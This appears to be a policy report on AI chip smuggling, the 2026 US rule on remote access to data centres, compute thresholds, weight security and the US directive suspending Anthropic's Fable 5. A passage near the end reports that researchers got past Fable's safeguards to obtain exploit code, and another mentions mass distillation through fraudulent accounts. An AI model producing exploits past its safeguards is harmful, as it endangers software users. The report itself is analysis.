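The combined range looks somewhat too narrow. Its lower end is higher than that of either method alone, because Epoch AI averaged the two and independent errors partly cancel in an average. But these errors may not be independent, since both methods draw on some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips. If journalists generally exaggerated the trade, both estimates would be too high.

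Two earlier estimates are lower, though well within each other's ranges. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk later produced an estimate for 2025. In H100e, with 90% ranges as Epoch AI reports them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
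| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it thinks smugglers moved more of the newest chips. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each of which counts as more than two H100s. The estimates are closer when measured in number of chips.

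The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates probably share some of the error.

### What the trade records add

Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Smugglers have a strong reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because Chinese law does not forbid the import.

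If the missing $3.2 billion were all servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. That is close to an upper limit for this route, because many servers contain no controlled chips. Part of the gap may also arise because customs services often record imports by country of origin but exports by their next stop. China could then record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as a Malaysian import, while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Hong Kong.

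C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments instead and found 50 that took restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, a little less than the price of one server full of chips. Chinese government records also showed universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often through companies without the relevant credentials.

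C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. The 50 shipments together are worth about half a percent of what Company-1 allegedly bought. Trade records can show which routes exist and who uses them, but searching them for chip names misses servers that smugglers declare as "adapters".

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia have both acted against chip smuggling, but with different legal tools. Singapore's government has said it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, and its prosecutors have used fraud law instead. A buyer who lies to a supplier about who will use a server can be committing fraud, whatever the server contains.

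In February 2025 Singapore charged three men on this basis, in cases involving $390 million worth of servers. The total matches the combined value of the Li Ming ($140 million) and Aperia ($250 million) cases on Epoch AI's list. The men could face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, and that investigators did not know whether this was their final destination. Prosecutors could bring the charges without knowing this, because the alleged crime was the lie rather than the export.

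Fraud law has limits too. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that after the joint inspection of Megaspeed, Singapore's police found that the executive they had investigated had committed no offence, but they warned her and barred her from returning. Investigations continue. Singapore also needs cooperation from suppliers, who are the victims of the fraud and hold the evidence of it. Its home affairs ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited help with an investigation into false declarations. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the company disputes this.

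Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 makes it an offence to send American AI chips out of the country without a permit, even if everyone in the deal knew where they were going. Prosecutors therefore do not have to find a supplier who believed a lie, which in principle makes the rule better for stopping smuggling. But smugglers can avoid applying for a permit by declaring the chips as something else. To catch them, customs officers have to inspect the right container or know which chips came into the country and are now missing. More than a year after the rule began, the trade ministry still did not know who was importing the chips.

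The two countries score fairly similarly on the Peddling Peril Index, which suggests that a general shortage of competent staff does not explain the difference. Singapore's investigators had a narrower task in the fraud cases. They could start with a particular order and check whether the buyer had told the truth, while Malaysian customs would have to pick out a few crates of servers from all the electronics leaving the country.

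Singapore and Malaysia also have different things to lose. Nvidia's accounts attributed 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, although few of the chips went there. Foreign companies use Singapore for such business partly because they trust its courts, and a reputation for fraud would put that business at risk. Malaysia has attracted data centres, and could lose some to its neighbours if it inspects them closely. But it could also lose its supply of chips if it gets a reputation for smuggling, and the US licence requirement of November 2026 greatly increased that risk.

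Singapore's efforts have produced more results so far, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Malaysia because most of the period covered by the trade records came before the permit rule. For the same reason, the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures does not show that the rule failed. Comparing those figures for 2026 and 2027 would give better evidence. If the gap stayed as wide and China's recorded imports from Malaysia remained high, the permit would probably be having little effect. If those imports fell but imports from Thailand or India rose, smugglers would have changed their route.

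### Failure, or a costly leak

The simplest case against the controls is that smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute. A single buyer allegedly obtained $2.5 billion worth of servers before anyone stopped it. In a non-exhaustive search, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It also cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests China had no severe shortage at the time.

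On the other hand, China would have bought far more chips without the controls. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to sell China 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. That is about seven times as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in over two years. The 3.4 million may be inflated, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more, and different sellers may have applied to serve the same customer. Even if real demand was only a third as large, those six months of demand were more than twice what smugglers supplied in two years.

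Smuggled chips also cost more. The margins of 28% and 106% in the earlier deterrence example come from two of the deals on Epoch AI's list. Buyers who pay double get about half as many chips for their money, and they may find it hard to get repairs and support. Many of the dealers whom journalists found were selling dozens or a few hundred chips at a time. Epoch AI's median is comparable to everything that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025, but chips spread over hundreds of buyers cannot easily train one large model. (Prosecutors describe much larger deliveries in the Supermicro case. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators traced those servers to the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.)

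The evidence therefore suggests that smuggling has weakened the controls as a limit on China's total compute, but not defeated them. The controls look much less effective at keeping chips from particular users. A military laboratory that needs 50 chips can buy them from one of the smaller dealers, and most of the institutions in the C4ADS records had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Better enforcement in Malaysia could considerably reduce the total, but it would have to be nearly perfect to stop an order of 50 chips.

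### Chips that Washington chose to sell

The United States also allows some chip sales to China, which enforcement in transit countries would not affect. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. This is true even when the chips are counted in H100 equivalents, since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. More than 30% of the approved chips were for four companies that have appeared on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military, though three of them were not on it when they got their licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

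Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped H200 sales would slow China's efforts to replace American chips, while newer generations stayed out of its reach. Each chip has to pass through the United States for inspection, and the US government takes 25% of the revenue. Alibaba received permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Even if the policy was a mistake, officials enforced the rule they had chosen.

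Far fewer chips reached China than the US had approved. None had arrived by May 2026, and a Commerce Department official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in the three months to the end of October, before halting shipments. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to about 120,000 H100s in an average quarter, so smugglers may have supplied more computing power than the legal trade did at its peak.

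A chip's model helps to separate the two problems. The United States has not licensed Blackwell chips such as the B200 for China, so finding one in a data centre there is a sign of weak enforcement somewhere along the route. An H200 there could have been smuggled or licensed. As more licensed H200s arrive, dealers will find it easier to pass off smuggled ones as legal, and investigators will need serial numbers to tell them apart.

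Licensed sales also make it harder to persuade other countries to help enforce the controls. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* reports that prosecutors publicised the Gatekeeper cases, which involved H200 chips, on the same day in December 2025 that Trump announced the H200 decision. American prosecutors can explain that only one seller had a licence, but a Malaysian minister asked to pay for more inspectors may still wonder why his country should stop a chip that Washington allows to be sold in return for a quarter of the revenue.

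## Computing power rented across borders

A Chinese company that can rent Nvidia's best chips abroad has much less reason to smuggle them. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a company whose engineers reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to develop AI models on American chips in data centres there, then bring the models back to China. A rule requiring permits for chip exports would not have stopped them, because no chip left Malaysia.

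To police the renting of computing power, officials need to know who the customer is, who owns it, and whether it is working for someone else. These facts can change without notice. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean start-up that was a permitted customer, the start-up becomes a forbidden one while the same job keeps running on the same chips. Cutting the customer off does not recover a model it has already trained and copied.

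### The rule of November 2026

BIS tried to close this route with an interim final rule, released on 15 November 2026 and effective four days later. The rule binds companies while the public comments on it, which it can do until 19 January 2027. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may therefore not have wanted it.

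The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS uses the same measure for single chips. A covered company is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

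The count includes "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work over a network as if they were one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two connected buildings.

If a data centre with chips already in place starts to serve covered companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved or changed owner. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

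The requirement also covers renting through a middleman. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it extends to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Read literally, this would cover a Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s and licenses its model to a firm in Shanghai.

One exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks which products or videos to show a user. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The exemption makes the rule harder to enforce, because the operator has to know both who a customer is and what it is computing. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos and trains chatbots, and the same chips can do both.

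The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported (National Law Review, 2026). American authorities can at least question the operators of these centres directly. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

### Five countries and the Emirates

The same rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. To use the exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report with details such as the parties, the product and the quantity. When deciding on a licence, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according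 to another National Law Review (2026) analysis. A country's enforcement capacity can therefore count for or against a licence to supply its companies with chips.

General enforcement capacity does not explain the list, however. Singapore ranks well above the United Arab Emirates in the Peddling Peril Index, and Indonesia well below both. Yet Singapore and Indonesia face the same case-by-case review, while the Emirates get better terms than either. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), most chips going to the Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve, and deliveries to approved companies need no licence. The same source counts about 45 countries to which exports of these chips now need a licence. Trade volume, known smuggling cases and relations with Washington probably all influenced these choices.

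When BIS approves companies instead of countries, it needs to trust only the few firms on its list, not every customs officer in the country, and it can remove a firm that breaks the terms. The exemption for American companies in the other five countries works similarly because American courts have jurisdiction over the parent company.

### How much computing power is 12 million units?

An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the limit is

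12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

This would fill 95 servers with eight chips each. At $300,000 a server, the price in the earlier smuggling example, they would cost about $28.5 million. The National Law Review puts the number of chips lower for newer models, at 334 for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for the B300.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and it is low by industry standards. The worldwide rule that BIS abandoned in 2025 would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s implies that the threshold's 758 H100s draw slightly less than one megawatt, before cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than ten megawatts.

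But a capable developer that stayed just under the limit, with 758 chips, could have trained one of the best open-weight models of its time in five months. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. On 758 H800s, that run would take 153 days, not counting the experiments beforehand. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in about two months.

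The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, or 7,000 in total. Each operator would be under the limit if it had no other covered customers. If the company ran a single job across all ten sites, BIS could argue that this linked them, but each operator would see only its own part.

For large data centres, the new limit is much stricter than the one Nvidia had set. Under Nvidia's 49% cap on Chinese business, an operator with 10,000 H100s could let Chinese companies use 4,900 of them, more than six times what the rule now allows without a licence.

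### Was renting already forbidden?

BIS claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. A rule from that year requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says the requirement always covered shipments on behalf of such a company, for example if the company was behind the purchase or was the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

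Taken alone, this reading is reasonable. An operator that buys 5,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them can fairly be said to have bought them "for" that company. The reading is also compatible with BIS's earlier advice that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, since shipping the chips would need a licence but renting out chips that were already there would not.

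BIS's own conduct makes the claim harder to accept. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS called supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Exporters would hardly have needed a red flag if these shipments already required a licence regardless of the model's purpose. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned firms in 2026 and said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using their chips because of it.

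BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control access to chips over a network. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. The House of Representatives passed it, but it has not become law, so WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the statements about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

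BIS clearly has authority over a new shipment of chips, so it can make the shipment conditional on who will rent them. Its authority is weaker when it requires a licence from a Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully and has merely signed a new customer. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

The claim about the past could bring BIS useful information if operators disclose old contracts in the hope of a lighter penalty. It could also discourage disclosure, because an operator who believed its business was legal now has to consider whether telling BIS about a Chinese customer amounts to a confession.

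### Who can find out who the customer is

The rule puts much of the work on chip sellers. They must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and be able to show these to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping, so sellers no longer benefit from not asking. But the seller loses money if the checks turn up a problem, and it sees only what the data centre gives it. A check at the time of sale is also of little use for a customer who arrives a year later.

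Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could keep records and check customers on behalf of regulators. A cloud company can tell how many chips a customer used, and for how long, from the billing information it already collects, without reading the customer's data.

The operator may not know who is behind the customer, and colocation operators have the least information. Gerald Mako's *The US-China AI Chip War*, published by Fulcrum, describes Chinese technology firms with several layers of holding companies, often in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong, which change with each merger or reorganisation. Even an honest operator can miss the Chinese parent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to information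 about their customers' customers.

Unlike a company, a host government can enter the building, compel local firms to name their owners, and prosecute those that lie. To do this, it needs a law, trained staff and the will to investigate. It cannot compel a registry in the Cayman Islands to disclose its records.

BIS depends on the other three for information, but it controls the most important sanction, the supply of chips. An operator that plans to expand, or to replace its chips every few years, has a lot to lose, but "future export restrictions" are a weak threat to one that already has all the chips it needs and can rent them out for years. BIS could still fine that company, though it would have trouble collecting if the company had no American assets or suppliers.

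A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to run similar checks themselves, screening remote users to keep out parties that BIS has not authorised. Verifying these checks is already hard for American officials in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, and would be much harder in Shanghai.

### Malaysia's plan and the hosts' objections

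On 12 November 2026, three days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the country would require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. Of 117 approved projects, 55 had begun operating. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that, according to Johari, some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

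The plan fits that problem fairly well. If a company has declared 20,000 H100s but its site draws only two megawatts, most of the chips are either switched off or somewhere else, and an inspector would know where to go first. However, Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from electricity use alone. The minister also did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

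These figures help much less with renting, because a Chinese customer's job uses the same chips and electricity as a Malaysian customer's. A cluster at the threshold of 758 H100s would use about 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. To enforce a limit on renting, the ministry would need the customer lists it still lacks. Johari said the ministry would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the new requirements, according to The Straits Times.

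The Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it, but operators with large Chinese customers need their American licences by mid-February. For at least part of 2027, the ministry will probably have to rely on what operators choose to tell it.

Malaysia has not openly resisted the rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari told operators on 18 November to comply with it. His ministry's difficulties are practical, and it had not issued an official notice because it was still asking Washington for clarification. Allies had objected more openly to the worldwide rule of January 2025, which, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS dropped amid protests from industry and partner governments.

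The five countries have grounds for complaint. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for a server that Microsoft can install next door without one, even if both would serve the same hospital. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. This may hardly affect Malaysian builders, since most of their clients are already American, but it will affect local operators that hoped to compete with those clients. Mako adds that a government that aligns too closely with the United States risks alienating China and losing Chinese investment.

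Mako thinks that many governments in the region lack institutional capacity rather than political will, though he considers Singapore much better prepared. Tracing owners and monitoring use across many new data centres takes expertise that several regulators do not yet have. He is surely right that this is difficult. His best evidence of political will is Malaysia's swift introduction of an export permit in 2025. But the permit required little of the data centres themselves, and Malaysia could have made them name their customers years ago. It may have chosen not to because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

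BIS intends to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. If Mako is right that capacity is the main problem, these penalties will achieve little.

### Thresholds on training compute

Some AI laws use computing power differently, to determine which models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. These thresholds measure the total computation used in training, whereas the BIS limit is a rate of computation.

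A developer can calculate the total from the design of the model. For the usual type of language model, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

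Someone who knows only the hardware can estimate the total as

C ≈ n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each, u the share of that speed the developer achieves, and t the time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, 20,000 of them reach 10²⁵ in about 15 days and 10²⁶ in about five months. The 758 chips of the BIS threshold would need just over a year for 10²⁵ and more than ten years for 10²⁶.

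Kenya's parliament could copy either number, but officials would need the developer's or the data centre's records to check whether a model had reached it. Estimates from the data centre's records can be far off, because a developer that achieved 20% of the chips' peak speed would have performed only two-fifths as many operations as one that achieved 50%. The operator may also be unable to tell whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. Hardware records are more useful for showing that a customer did not reach the number. For example, a customer that used 758 H100s for a month cannot have reached 10²⁵ operations on them, even at full speed.

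The EU can demand a developer's records and fine it for withholding them or for failing to report that a model has passed the threshold. California has many of the leading developers within its borders, and its law protects employees who report certain dangers. A country without such leverage has to take the developer's word. It could instead write its law to cover any model that a developer has reported to the European Commission, which must publish a list under the Act. Kenyan officials, for example, would then have nothing to calculate, but the EU would decide which models Kenyan law covered.

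Even perfect checking would miss some capable models. By the formula above, using the 37 billion parameters that are active at any one time, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

### Who hosts the data centres, and training across several of them

The power to inspect the hardware is very unevenly spread. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 large AI computing systems and found that 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and may well omit secretive owners.

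In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins surveyed the regions where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips and sorted countries into three groups. One group hosts chips suited to training advanced models, another mainly hosts chips better suited to running finished ones, and the third, which includes most countries, hosts none. The census covers only chips that anyone can rent, so it leaves out data centres that developers build for themselves. It also doesn't count the chips at each site.

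A government has only partial control over a data centre within its borders. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the same researchers found that host countries depend heavily on foreign companies both to own the data centres and to supply the chips. Malaysian inspectors could enter a Microsoft data centre in Johor, but the customer accounts may be in the United States, where a court can order Microsoft to produce them. If the operator is Chinese, Malaysia's may be the only government outside China able to find out much.

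Developers can also spread a single training run over several data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini models in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect sites in different regions, because one site often cannot supply enough power or cooling. The main difficulty is that the chips constantly exchange results, and long distances make this slow.

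Better methods reduce that need. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. The model was small, but it was as good as one trained in the normal way and required 500 times less communication. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model of 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. Training on one trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. These experiments show that models can be trained over ordinary internet connections, but the models were far from the frontier. Large companies with their own fast links between sites are much closer to training a frontier model across several locations.

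Splitting a training run across countries does not change its total under European or Californian law, since both count all the operations wherever they take place, but it can leave the developer as the only party that knows the total. If a developer divides a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among ten data centres in ten countries, each host can find evidence of only 2 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. The hosts could discover the true size by combining their records, but only if all ten keep such records and can tell that the jobs belong together.

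## Model weights and access to models

However many data centres share a training run, it ends in a file that one person can copy. Suppose the finished model has one trillion parameters and its developer stores each of them in one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A line that carries one gigabit a second moves them in

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. Many offices have such a line, and a portable drive that fits in a pocket can hold the whole file. Users often store each parameter in half a byte instead, which costs some quality and halves the time.

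The conditions that help customs officers stop guns or chips do not hold for model weights. A file of weights has no bulk and does not set off scanners. Once encrypted, it looks like any other data, and it can leave a country over any network connection. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. If a court orders a thief to return the file, it cannot know whether he kept another copy.

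In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people had already saved them and begun to build on them.

How much control remains over a model depends on whether the developer keeps it to itself, lets customers use it over a network, or publishes its weights.

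### Closed weights and the control of January 2025

While a company keeps a model's weights on its own machines, control over them depends on the company's security and on the state that can punish the company or a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. It concludes that protection against theft by the most capable states would take years to develop and need government help.

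A company can slow the copying of model weights out of a data centre by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 93 days to get out. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. They are harder to set for a model with many customers, because a billion replies a day at four kilobytes each come to four terabytes of legitimate traffic, four times the size of the model. The company therefore has to monitor each machine separately.

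The home state can prosecute a thief who stays within its reach. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres for the benefit of China. He had uploaded files to a personal account for about a year. If he had taken model weights, the conviction would not have recovered them.

The United States tried to go further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to anywhere in the world. BIS would have refused licences by default except for a short list of countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The rule also covered weights that foreigners trained abroad on certain chips subject to American controls, so a French company with a large enough model might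 have needed American permission to send it to Brazil.

BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest model with published weights, because controlling the closed model's weights would achieve little if anyone could download a larger model. A foreign developer could therefore loosen the American control. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed American model below that figure would have become exempt. BIS acknowledged at the time that it knew of no model large enough to be covered.

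Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO. Two days before the deadline, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, but it did not remove it from the regulations. After a GAO decision, the law firm Pillsbury warned that the rule was still legally in effect, which left companies to judge the risk of ignoring it. BIS deleted the control on weights only in November 2026, Morrison Foerster reported. In the rule that made this change, BIS wrote that the 2025 framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

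Nobody therefore knows from experience whether a licence requirement stops model weights from leaving a country. It would probably have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would not have applied for a licence. It would mainly have affected companies that wanted to run their own models in foreign data centres.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

When the United States first used export controls against a particular frontier model, it targeted the model's users. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against such uses, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

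On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

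Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company had refused. Anthropic, however, called the flaw narrow. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it.

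An order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. To open an account, a customer gave an email address and filled in a form with no field for nationality, and a cheap VPN service hides a user's location, as the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. Checking only the account holder would not have been enough for business customers either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that firms had built the models into internal tools, so a foreign employee in Chicago could reach Fable without logging in to it.

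The order gave Anthropic no time to check its customers' ownership or nationality, so the only safe way to comply was to withdraw access for everyone. With more time, Anthropic could have restricted access more selectively. It had already barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms in 2025, and banks routinely check passports. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic restored their access.

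### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. BIS can send one without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never one so broad.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China. The letter nevertheless applied to Canadians and Germans, and did not specify the military-intelligence use of concern. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

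Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce had to show that letting someone use them was an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a user who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights, the design or the code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as its release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code.

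Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that some of the capability does leave the country. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Distillation gives the government a good reason to want checks for linked accounts and limits on how much each customer can extract, but it hardly justifies cutting off an individual user in Toronto.

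Rozenshtein suggests another route. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that explains how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they would help to make. Rozenshtein also thinks that weights fit export law much better than access does. But the users never received the weights, so a control on weights would mainly have hit Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to fix the safeguards. (Both analyses treat the control of January 2025 as already gone by then. It was still in the regulations, but for the same reason it would not have helped Commerce much.)

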